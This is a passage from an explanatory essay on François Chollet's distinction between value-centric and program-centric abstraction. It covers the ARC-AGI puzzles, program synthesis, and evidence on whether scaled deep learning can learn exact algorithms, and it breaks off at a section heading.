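# Chollet's Type 1 and Type 2 abstraction and the limits of deep learning

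## Skill, intelligence and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet uses the terms Type 1 and Type 2 abstraction for two ways of generalizing from particular cases. Type 1, or value-centric, abstraction merges things that lie close together on a continuous measure of similarity. Type 2, or program-centric, abstraction merges procedures that share the same discrete structure. Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued in 2024 that deep learning does Type 1 well but Type 2 badly. He said that closing the gap would require machines to search through programs, and that larger models would not close it. As evidence he pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles he designed, which people found easy and language models could hardly solve.

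According to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer in these puzzles, reasoning models have nearly saturated the first version of the test. These are language models that learn to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Some observers think their success confirms Chollet's argument because the models do something like a search on each new problem, while others think it refutes the argument because the models are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent.

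### Deep learning and the case for scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Deep learning fits those numbers to data in a network of many layers. Chollet described this process geometrically in *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras Blog post he adapted in May 2017 from his textbook. The software first turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer moves the points by a simple transformation, and together the layers form one very complicated transformation. He compared this to uncrumpling a paper ball with many small movements.

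Gradient descent is the procedure that finds the parameters. The training software measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss, L), works out how the loss would change with each parameter, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the step size. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and computes w × x, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. With w = 1 the network outputs 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, the next step moves it to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3. The method requires a slope, so the transformation has to be smooth and continuous. Much of Chollet's later argument is based on that constraint.

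A large language model, or LLM, is a network that learns in this way to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. In the classic setup, training then stops, and the parameters stay the same while people use the model.

Scaling laws describe how such models improve as they grow. In a common form, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N: L(N) ≈ (N₀/N)^α. Researchers estimate the constants N₀ and α from smaller models. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 20%. Similar curves describe the effect of more data and more computing power. A laboratory can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to build it.

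The pure scaling view is that more data, parameters and computing power, in essentially the same kind of model, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2024 joint lecture with Chollet, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize contest with him, presented this view sympathetically before disagreeing with it. In his account, researchers tried for decades to build human expertise into their programs, partly because computing was expensive. But the cost of computing has fallen about a hundredfold every decade since 1940. On his curve, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $40 billion in 2013 and $400 million in 2023, and will cost $4 million in 2033. Once computing was cheap, general learning methods took over image recognition, Go, protein folding and language, and LLMs began reaching human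 level on one benchmark after another. The trend showed no sign of stopping, and most of the industry expected it to continue until AGI.

Chollet dates the height of this belief to early 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes GPT-4 as essentially a scaled-up GPT-3 that performed much better. Believers expected a GPT-5 built the same way to improve further, and general intelligence eventually to emerge by itself. They needed no separate theory of reasoning, because if reasoning helps to predict text, a big enough network with enough training ought to learn it. Knoop objected that this conclusion follows only if AGI is defined as having skills rather than being able to learn them.

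### Program synthesis

Program synthesis is an older and much smaller field, and Chollet thinks it supplies what deep learning lacks. A synthesis system looks for a program that fits a specification, often just a few examples of inputs and outputs, whereas deep learning adjusts numbers in a fixed formula. The system builds candidate programs from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations that someone has chosen for the kind of problem at hand.

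Take a DSL with three operations on small grids of numbers: *mirror* flips the grid left to right, *turn* rotates it a quarter-turn clockwise, and *paint* changes every 1 to a 2. The task is to find the program behind two examples:

```
Example 1:   1 0   →   0 2
             0 0       0 0

Example 2:   1 1   →   0 2
             0 0       0 2
```

A brute-force search tries the three one-step programs first, and none of them reproduces the first example. Of the nine two-step programs, four fit the first example, because mirroring and turning have the same effect on a grid with a single 1 in the top left corner. The second example rules out the two that use *mirror*, leaving "*turn*, then *paint*" and the same two steps in reverse order, which always give the same result. The search has needed only two examples to find a program that works on any grid of this kind.

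Program search is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. Three operations give 3ⁿ programs of length n, which is manageable when n is small. The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 had 142 operations to choose from and, according to Chollet (2023) in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, tried combinations of up to four. If any operation can follow any other, there are about 400 million sequences of four operations and nearly 58 billion of five. This combinatorial explosion limits program synthesis much as the need for data limits deep learning. A network needs examples that densely cover the whole problem, while a program search needs only a handful but can find only short programs.

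### Skill and intelligence

Behind the ARC puzzles is a definition that Chollet set out in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Skill is how well a system does at a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. The paper puts this in the terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Stripped of that machinery, the formula is roughly an average, over a range of tasks, of

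(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Two programs might play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is much more intelligent. An engineer who writes good openings into a chess program raises its skill, but also raises the prior knowledge in the denominator. Chollet's favorite historical example is also from chess. In the 1970s Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed chess as a goal for the field, hoping that a machine would need something like human thought to play it well. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but researchers learned very little about thought from it.

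In the lectures Chollet compared skill to a road network, which takes you between places it already connects, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as needed. He said that calling the network intelligent confuses a process with its output. On the day the ARC Prize launched, he likewise said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that believers in scale were "confusing skill and intelligence."

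Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic reply, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, makes the stronger criticism that Chollet's approach may be so closely tied to one class of abstraction puzzle that it ends up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This criticism seems to me to apply more to the ARC test than to the 2019 formula, which contains no grids and could in principle use any range of tasks. But ARC is how people have applied the definition in practice, so the criticism affects any conclusion drawn from ARC scores.

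Chollet applies the same contrast to language models, which he describes as databases of "skill programs", each of which maps a set of situations to suitable responses. With unlimited memory, a model could store a lookup table. Because its parameters are limited, training forces it to build new programs from pieces of old ones, which lets it generalize a little beyond its data. A prompt works as a query to this database. For example, "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" retrieves a piece of knowledge and a program for changing style, then applies the program to the knowledge. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" moves the query to a nearby point and returns a slightly different answer.

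Chollet argues for this view partly by comparing LLMs with word2vec, an earlier system that represented words as points in space. Moving a fixed distance in one direction turned a singular noun into its plural, though nobody had programmed that in. He thinks LLMs learn similar but far more elaborate functions, up to "write this like Shakespeare". On this account, a model has many skills but lacks intelligence, the ability to build new ones. Knoop and Chollet allowed that there is a spectrum between skill and intelligence, and this view leaves open how far along it a model might get.

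### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his 2019 definition of intelligence. Two successors followed, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Each task in the original shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell of the output right. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colors. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits.

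*ARC Prize 2024*, the contest report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), uses task 0ca9ddb6 as its printed example. The inputs are black grids with a few single colored cells. In the outputs, every red cell has yellow cells added at its four diagonal corners, and every blue cell has orange cells added directly above, below, left and right. Cells of other colors stay the same. Most people see the rule within seconds. It takes only two sentences to state, but the next task will have a different rule.

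The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that the world contains objects and that things can touch or enclose one another, plus some elementary counting. Children have these ideas by about age four. No task requires language or facts about the world. Chollet tried to hold the denominator of his formula steady by giving people and machines the same prior knowledge and the same three or so examples. Solvers get two guesses at each test grid, though the 2020 contest allowed three.

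ARC has 1,000 tasks in four sets, and a score on one set does not imply the same score on another. The 400 public training tasks are easy and teach the format. The public evaluation set has another 400 tasks, which are harder. A semi-private set of 100 is used to test commercial models over the internet, with some risk that the tasks leak to the companies. The last 100 tasks are private and are used only to test programs running offline.

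### Results before reasoning models

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest version of the test, reports that 913 teams competed for $20,000. Chollet had predicted that program synthesis would win, and it did. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%. J. S. Wind won with the brute-force search over 142 operations. The runners-up solved 18.7% of the tasks with a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidate programs from the better old ones.

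| Solver | Score | Task set | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | about 20% | Private | Brute-force search, three guesses |
| GPT-3 | 0% | Public evaluation | Direct prompting |
| Best entry by the end of 2023 | 33% | Private | Contest entry |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | Semi-private | Direct prompting, one guess |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9% | Public evaluation | Direct prompting, one guess |
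| Two human testers | 97% and 98% | Private | Together they solved all 100 |

Chollet's figures for the winner vary between 19% and 20.6%. GPT-3 and GPT-4o can be compared only on the public evaluation set, where GPT-4o scored nine percentage points higher after four years of growth in language models. Even that gain is doubtful, because the public tasks and their solutions were on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents end up in most models' training data. In 2023 Chollet was already asking whether scores of 5 to 10% came from crude reasoning or from memory. The difference matters because crude reasoning might improve with scale, while memorized patterns would need patching one at a time.

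The success of program search also complicates ARC's use as a test of intelligence. When the organizers pooled all the 2020 entries, the combination solved 49% of the private set, so simple brute force could solve almost half of the test. Wind had written much of his program's prior knowledge into the DSL by hand. Knoop conceded that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence. The contest showed that program search suits these puzzles, but left open whether a machine that uses it is any more intelligent than GPT-3.

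Chollet and colleagues attributed the slow rise in scores from 20% to 33% to a lack of progress toward AGI. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone was attempting the test. Fewer than one in ten of the AI researchers Knoop asked in the San Francisco Bay Area had heard of it. The ARC Prize opened in June 2024, offering more than $1 million, and within about four months the best score had risen by more than 20 percentage points.

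### Where the distinction comes from

That summer and autumn, Chollet used the two kinds of abstraction to explain to a wider audience why language models did so badly on ARC. He presented them in his keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August 2024, and a podcast released the talk in October as *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*. He and Knoop also toured more than a dozen American universities with the argument and repeated it online on October 24.

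The idea is several years older. The 2017 blog post contrasts the "local generalization" of neural networks with the "extreme generalization" of people and suggests computer programs as the right material for abstract models, but it does not divide abstraction into two types. By December 2020 Chollet was lecturing on the kinds of abstraction that deep learning can and cannot manage alone, as the newsletter Dynamically Typed reported in *Abstraction and Reasoning at NeurIPS 2020*. The second edition of *Deep Learning with Python* followed in 2021, and the companion notebook to its *Conclusions* chapter lists a section on "the two poles of abstraction", with parts on value-centric and program-centric analogy. The labels "type 1" and "type 2" were on his slides by 2023, at a computer-vision workshop. In the October 2024 lecture he went further, saying that there are exactly two ways to draw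 an analogy and that all cognition combines them.

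## The two kinds of abstraction

Both kinds of abstraction involve comparing several things, dropping the details that do not matter and keeping what the things have in common. Knoop and Chollet call the comparison step analogy. In their view, someone good at spotting analogies can draw powerful general ideas from a few cases and use them widely. Type 1 and Type 2 differ in the test for whether two things are alike, and therefore in what remains.

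### Type 1: distances and prototypes

Type 1 abstraction relies on a distance function, which measures how far apart two things are. *Deep Learning with Python* uses the example of beetles in a backyard. Suppose you measure each beetle's length and width in millimeters and get (10, 4), (11, 6) and (12, 5) for three small ones, and (30, 12) and (32, 14) for two large ones. The straight-line distance between (10, 4) and (11, 6) is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, while (10, 4) and (30, 12) are about 21.5 apart. So you merge the small beetles into their average, (11, 5), and the large ones into theirs, (31, 13).

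These averages are prototypes. No beetle in the yard measures (11, 5), but that point can stand for all three small ones. When you find a new beetle of (13, 5), you compare it with two prototypes instead of five beetles. It is much closer to the small prototype, so you expect it to bite if the small beetles do. Chollet thinks that human perception and intuition work this way, and that neural networks do too, although they use far more measurements, which are determined by training. Any two points have some distance between them, so a Type 1 comparison always gives an answer, and the answer is a matter of degree.

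### Type 2: structures and open slots

Type 2 abstraction compares programs, which Chollet treats as graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by arrows. In a program, the points are operations and the arrows show which operations use which results. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can pair off their points so that every arrow in one has a matching arrow in the other. Two family trees, for example, are isomorphic if changing the names in one would turn it into the other. Subgraph isomorphism is the same relation between parts of graphs, as when two large families each contain a couple with three children. For programs, paired points must also be the same operation.

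Take two small programs, one for a shop and one for an office:

```
Shop:    basket → keep the red items      → take their prices → sum
Office:  staff  → keep the people in Paris → take their ages   → sum
```

Groceries and employees have little in common, and a distance function based on their features would put them far apart. But both programs filter a list, select one number from each remaining entry, and sum the numbers. You can keep this shared structure and leave a slot open wherever the two differ:

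```
total(list, property, value, field):
    keep the entries of list whose property equals value
    take the field of each one
    sum the results
```

The shop's program is now total(basket, color, red, price), and the office's is total(staff, city, Paris, age). The same program will add up the delays of one airline's flights, though neither example involved flights. On the podcast CoRecursive, the programmer Rúnar Bjarnason described this kind of abstraction as punching holes in a program and filling them in later.

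Two examples were enough here, whereas a reliable prototype usually takes many. However, the match has to be exact. If the office wanted the average age instead of the total, the programs would share only the filter and select steps, and the abstract program would have to end after those steps or gain another slot.

### Adding 40-digit numbers

Addition can be done with either kind of abstraction. Someone who remembers that 20 + 30 is 50 and 20 + 40 is 60 can interpolate to guess that 20 + 35 is halfway between, at 55. The guess is exact here because sums rise smoothly as the numbers rise.

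Blending remembered examples works much less well for adding long strings of digits. A number made of forty 4s plus a number made of forty 5s equals a number made of forty 9s. If the last 5 becomes a 6, the sum becomes a 1 followed by forty zeros, so changing one of the 80 digits in the question changes every digit of the answer. A system that blends the nearest sums it remembers could get the size of the answer almost right and still get most of the digits wrong. It also couldn't memorize every case, because there are about 8 × 10⁷⁹ pairs of 40-digit numbers.

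The procedure that children learn in school avoids this problem. You start at the right with a carry of 0. In each column, you add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry a 1 if the result is 10 or more. In the example, 4 + 6 makes 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 5 + 1, which is 10 again, and so on to the left edge, where the final carry becomes the leading 1. The procedure repeats one step forty times, and it works whether or not anyone has added these numbers before. Chollet believes that neural networks add by interpolation, though whether they could learn the exact procedure is a separate question.

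### From single facts to new models

Knoop and Chollet place the two ways of adding on a longer scale, which runs from weak to strong abstraction:

- **Factoids** are isolated facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Knoop and Chollet write them as functions with no arguments, because nothing in them can vary.
- **Organized knowledge** joins related facts into a function with a variable, such as 2 + x. Interpolation fills the gaps, but the answers get worse far from the known cases.
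- **General models** are procedures like carrying, which give the right answer for any input.
- **Model generation** is the ability to produce such a procedure for a problem nobody prepared you for. This is what Chollet means by intelligence.
- **Efficient model generation** does so from very little information, and he equates it with AGI.

In October 2024, Chollet placed language models between organized knowledge and general models on his scale of abstraction. The scale measures how broadly an abstraction applies, while the two types describe how a mind or machine forms it. The scale and the types overlap in his examples, where interpolation (Type 1) produces organized knowledge and an exact algorithm (Type 2) is a general model. Chollet says that neither type achieves much alone, although this overlap can make Type 2 look like a more advanced form of Type 1.

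Abstraction cannot help with a problem that shares nothing with earlier ones. Chollet therefore assumes that such problems do not really occur, and calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns by reflecting a few glass beads in mirrors, and he thinks experience likewise recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning." For example, a person from the 17th century who saw a jet might describe it as a big, loud metal bird that does not flap its wings. On this view, an intelligent system must extract the reusable parts of experience and recombine them to handle new situations.

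The hypothesis is appealing but hard to test as it stands, because Chollet gives no estimate of how many parts there are, and almost any two things resemble each other in some respect. ARC cannot settle whether it is true, because he built the puzzles from a short list of basic ideas. If a system solves them by recombining those ideas, that shows only that the hypothesis holds for ARC, where it is true by design.

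### How the types work together

Chollet's favorite example of the two types working together is chess. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. An experienced player instead considers only about three promising moves at each turn, which leaves 3⁴, or 81, sequences. The player finds these moves through Type 1 abstraction, by recognizing that the position resembles others from past games, and then uses Type 2 abstraction to work through the consequences step by step. Intuition makes the calculation feasible, but the player may never consider a winning move that looks strange.

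Chollet makes a similar point about mathematicians, who usually have a vague idea of where a proof is going before they write out its exact steps. Recognizing objects in a scene, which looks like pure perception, also involves some reasoning about how the objects relate to one another.

### Kahneman's two systems

The labels recall the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. Knoop and Chollet make the comparison themselves, along with one to the left and right halves of the brain, but call it a metaphor. Kahneman's systems differ in how a person thinks, whereas Chollet's types differ in how things are compared, so either type of comparison can be fast or slow. A wine taster who spends ten minutes deciding which of two vintages a sample most resembles makes a slow, effortful Type 1 comparison. Finding two identical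 pieces of code is a Type 2 comparison, yet a compiler can do it automatically in a millisecond.

A closer precursor is Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996). Sloman contrasted an associative system, whose computations reflect similarity and closeness in time, with a rule-based system that operates on symbolic structures containing variables. These variables serve the same function as Chollet's open slots.

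Theories of this kind have had many critics in psychology. Evans and Stanovich (2013) quote several, who object that a single system could explain the same evidence and that the theories lack conceptual clarity. The first objection does little to weaken Chollet's position, because he does not claim that the brain contains two separate systems. But the second applies to any division of thought into two kinds, including his.

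### The same network can do both

An experiment on ARC suggests that equating Type 1 with neural networks and Type 2 with conventional software is too simple. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two copies of one language model on the same artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that turns each example's input into its output, and the other learned to produce the answer grid directly.

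On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the program writer solved 18.8% and the direct predictor 15.3%. Together they solved 26.5%, so their solutions overlapped on only about 30 tasks. Copies trained from different random starting points divided the tasks in much the same way, which suggests the split was not an accident of training. Writing programs worked better on tasks that required exact computation or combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better on fuzzy, perceptual tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that ARC contestants noticed the same split as soon as direct prediction began to work, in late 2023.

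These results are good evidence that Chollet's distinction is real and that one kind of network can serve either type of abstraction. They do not show that the network handled Type 2 by itself. The program-writing network could produce 2,048 candidate programs per task, and ordinary software ran them and discarded those that failed on the examples. Some of the network's advantage in exact computation must have come from that software.

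### Cases that strain the definitions

Programs can do the same thing without having the same structure. Another way to total the red items is to multiply each price by 1 if the item is red and by 0 if it is not, then add the results. This gives the same answer for every basket, but the program has no filter step, so its graph doesn't match the office's. You could rewrite the program before comparing the graphs, but someone has to find the right rewrite, and no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing.

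Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same difficulty in the Structure-Mapping Engine, an older program that finds analogies much as Type 2 prescribes. The program takes logical statements describing two situations, such as the solar system and the atom, and looks for the largest consistent match between their relations. But a person has to write the statements. Mitchell's example is Joe Biden's description of himself as a bridge to a future generation of leaders. If the Golden Gate is written as a bridge relation with three parts (the bridge and the land on either side) and Biden's is written with only two, the program will not pair them. People see the likeness anyway and adjust their descriptions of the situations to fit.

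The programming essay *Abstraction* points out the opposite problem, that two pieces of code can be identical but have different purposes. A shop might multiply by 1.2 to add a 20% tax, and an engineer might do so to add a 20% safety margin. If the two were merged, changing the tax would wrongly change the safety margin too.

Everyday concepts are even harder to assign to one type. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that chess, solitaire, tennis and children's singing games have no single feature in common that makes them all games. Instead, they share overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. The concept of a game seems to fit neither type neatly. Games have no exact structure in common, as Type 2 would require, and many of the similarities that matter, such as taking turns or having an opponent, are relations between players, which Type 1 would lose if it simply averaged features.

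Finally, a continuous function can imitate a discrete one. For example, suppose a rule returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. A cubic curve can give exactly the right answers for 0, 1, 2 and 3, but at 4 it gives 8 instead of 0. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet concedes that one could reason by embedding programs in a continuous space, much as one can fit a polynomial to any set of points, and that a computer does its continuous mathematics with 1s and 0s. He concludes that the types are "more of a spectrum" in practice and that hardly any task involves only one, but that some kinds of problem clearly suit one type better. For example, he says that recognizing handwritten digits with hand-coded rules might take thousands of lines of code to reach 90% accuracy.

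### Are there exactly two?

That concession is in tension with Chollet's statement in the 2024 lecture that there are exactly two ways to draw an analogy. He defined both and gave examples, but offered no argument against a third way, or against the two being forms of one thing. The forum post *Public Static* defines abstraction as throwing away as much information as possible while keeping the ability to predict, a single definition that covers both the formula n + n = 2n and a street map of New York. *Abstractness, specificity, and complexity in software design* (2017) also describes two types, but they differ from Chollet's. Simplifying abstraction makes a thing easier to understand, while generalizing abstraction makes it reusable, sometimes without making it simpler.

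A single process also has experimental support. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers that fitted a hidden concept and asked which others would fit. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people accepted powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, as if they had found a rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they became gradually less confident that a number fitted the farther it was from the examples.

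Joshua Tenenbaum reproduced both patterns with one formula. Each possible concept h gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times 1/|h|ⁿ, where |h| is how many numbers it contains and n is the number of examples. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so four examples favor the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. One concept gets most of the weight, so the judgment looks like a rule. For the other set, the examples favor "16 to 23" over "15 to 24" by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Many intervals keep some weight, and averaging over them produces a gradual decline. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a pure similarity model and 47% for a pure rule model. However, Tenenbaum supplied the list of possible concepts, which included both mathematical properties and intervals, so the formula explains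 how a learner might choose between them but not where they come from.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, offer a more useful way to distinguish similarity from rules, by asking whether a match must be exact and whether the thing in memory is more abstract than the new case. They show that the two notions are otherwise easily confused, since for any rule you can define a "distance" that is 0 when the rule treats two things alike and 1 when it does not.

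| | Memory holds a specific case | Memory holds something more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Memory bank | Rule |
| Partial match | Similarity to past cases | Prototype |

Chollet's factoids belong in the memory bank, his programs with open slots among the rules, and his beetles among the prototypes. If abstraction means dropping details, only the two entries in the right-hand column count. This is a better argument for two kinds of abstraction than any Chollet gave in the lecture. But it divides abstraction by whether the match is exact, while Chollet also divides it by whether the things compared are points in a space or structures. These distinctions are independent, because structures can also match partially. Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater mention AI systems that measure the similarity of graphs. Chollet's case against scaling can still hold, because it requires only that exact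 structural matching be a distinct ability that deep learning lacks.

### Copycat

Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Mitchell developed in the 1980s, shows what partial matching between structures can look like. It solves puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ppqqrrss* change to?" Most people prefer *ppqqrrtt*, treating each pair as one letter. The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with its successor, would give *ppqqrrst*. Hofstadter calls the shift from "letter" to "group of letters" a conceptual slippage. In *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013), his research group describes two analogous situations as sharing one "conceptual skeleton" once you allow certain slippages, some more of a stretch than others.

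As Mitchell explains, Copycat stores its concepts in a network whose links represent distances that change as the program runs. Many small agents build and destroy groupings and correspondences between the strings, at first almost at random and then more predictably as a coherent picture forms. These structures resemble Type 2 abstraction, and the distances resemble Type 1. In Chollet's account of chess the two types alternate, but in Copycat they affect each other. The current distances between concepts affect which structures match, and the structures found so far change those distances. Mitchell argues that analogy requires this feedback, because describing a situation and matching it to another cannot be separate steps.

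Copycat's main weakness was that its designers had to build its network of concepts by hand. ConceptSIR, a recent successor described in *ARCANA* (2026), replaces that network with a language model, whose general knowledge is used to suggest related concepts. The system turns those concepts into code, runs it, and uses the results to revise both the concepts and the code.

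## The argument that scaling deep learning is not enough

Chollet's case against the pure scaling view has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make new programs for new tasks.
2. Making new programs requires Type 2 abstraction.
3. A network fitted by gradient descent interpolates between its training examples, which is Type 1 abstraction.
4. A bigger network with more data covers more tasks, but handles them in the same way.

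Chollet concludes that bigger networks will not become intelligent by themselves, and that researchers must add discrete search. The premises support the first claim better than the second, because even if all four are true, something other than discrete search might supply the missing Type 2 abstraction.

### New tasks and familiar ones

Premise 1 is a definition, so it should be judged by whether the distinction it draws matters. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people also learn by drill. Nobody learns mathematics from the axioms of set theory, and children spend years on algebra exercises. He asked whether it would matter that Chollet called it memorization if a company recorded the screens of all remote workers and trained a model to do their jobs. Chollet agreed that memorization could automate a great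 deal, provided the work never changed. But he said the world does change, so no training set can contain everything a worker will face. He expected there to be more software engineers in 2029 than in 2024.

Patel also gave the counterexample of Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a dictionary and grammar book for it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation," Patel objected. The objection is fair here, because Chollet did not say what the template was or how anyone could check. He did say that if a language model scored 80% on ARC, and its developers had not tried to anticipate the puzzles in training, he would take that as a sign of progress toward AGI.

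### The failures of 2024

Chollet's evidence for premises 3 and 4 included three simple tasks besides ARC. One was the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a key of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and with a key of 9 it becomes LJC. Chollet told Patel that language models could handle keys of 3 and 5, which are common in online examples, but failed with 9.

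Another task was a family riddle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. According to Knoop and Chollet, models answered correctly for common values of N and M but not for unusual ones. The third task was adding numbers, which models still did unreliably. Chollet inferred that the models' performance depended only on how familiar a task was to them.

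That inference goes too far. A model that had memorized the common keys and also had an unreliable general method would show the same gap between keys 3 and 9. Error rates for all 25 keys might have distinguished the two explanations, but Chollet gave none. The examples also describe models from 2024, and he expected companies to patch such failures one by one. The examples are now part of the history of the argument and may not hold for current models.

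### Adapting without a program search

Premise 2 had a possible counterexample before the ARC Prize opened. Jack Cole, an ARC contestant, had scored about 35% with a small language model of 240 million parameters. For every test puzzle, his software made a copy of the model and trained it further on that puzzle. Chollet told Patel that the method worked "extremely well," but that such a system would score only 1 or 2% without the extra training.

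The extra training was ordinary gradient descent, so Cole's system adapted to each puzzle without searching through discrete programs. Chollet replied that Cole had first trained the model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles, whereas a five-year-old does well on ARC without any practice. The test puzzles may therefore have been close enough to the practice ones for interpolation to work. We can't tell from the score alone whether they were, but the jump from 2% to 35% suggests that adapting to the puzzle at hand mattered a great deal, whatever the method.

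### What a network can represent and what training finds

Chollet defends premise 3 by saying that a neural network is a big curve, and a curve can generalize only near its data. This conflates the claim that no setting of the parameters would make a network follow an exact algorithm with the claim that gradient descent would not find such a setting if it existed.

The claim about parameter settings is false. *TinyAdder*, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), adds two 10-digit numbers with 100% accuracy using 36 parameters that its maker set by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs a contest for the smallest such network, keeps hand-coded entries separate from trained ones because hand-coded entries prove that a transformer can represent addition, whether or not training would find the solution.

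Training can also produce small transformers that add accurately. Papailiopoulos first asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that added 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of 10-digit numbers, so networks this small cannot be storing the answers.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what one trained network does. They taught a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but with 113 positions instead of 12. There are 113², or 12,769, possible sums. The network trained on 30% of them and soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy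 on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The network had learned to turn a clock hand. It converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then uses the standard trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, which amounts to turning the hand by a and then by b. Each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

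Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would score almost as high, at 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose cosines all peak together only at the right answer. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95%.

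So gradient descent can find an exact procedure and build it out of smooth functions. When Patel raised grokking in the interview, Chollet called it "memorization plus regularization." In his account, training keeps simplifying a memorized table until the table begins to generalize. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that grokking requires regularization, a penalty that favors simpler networks. But they found that the clock procedure grew alongside the memorized answers, not out of them, and that the penalty removed those answers afterward.

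A better reply for Chollet is that the network trained on nearly a third of all possible sums, whereas a program search needs only a handful of examples, and that the network never had to handle a number outside the 113 it was trained on. The result also depends on how the network is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers got different circuits for the same task when they changed the training settings.

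Modular addition is not the only case, though. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3²⁺⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier researchers missed this structure because they used mathematical tools suited to addition.

The forum post *Deep learning as program synthesis* contradicts premise 3. It describes learning as an attempt to reconstruct the program that produced a set of observations, and proposes that deep learning already does this. Patel suggested something similar about the middle layers of a transformer. Chollet said this was possible, but that a model able to build even simple new programs should be able to solve ARC.

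### Longer numbers

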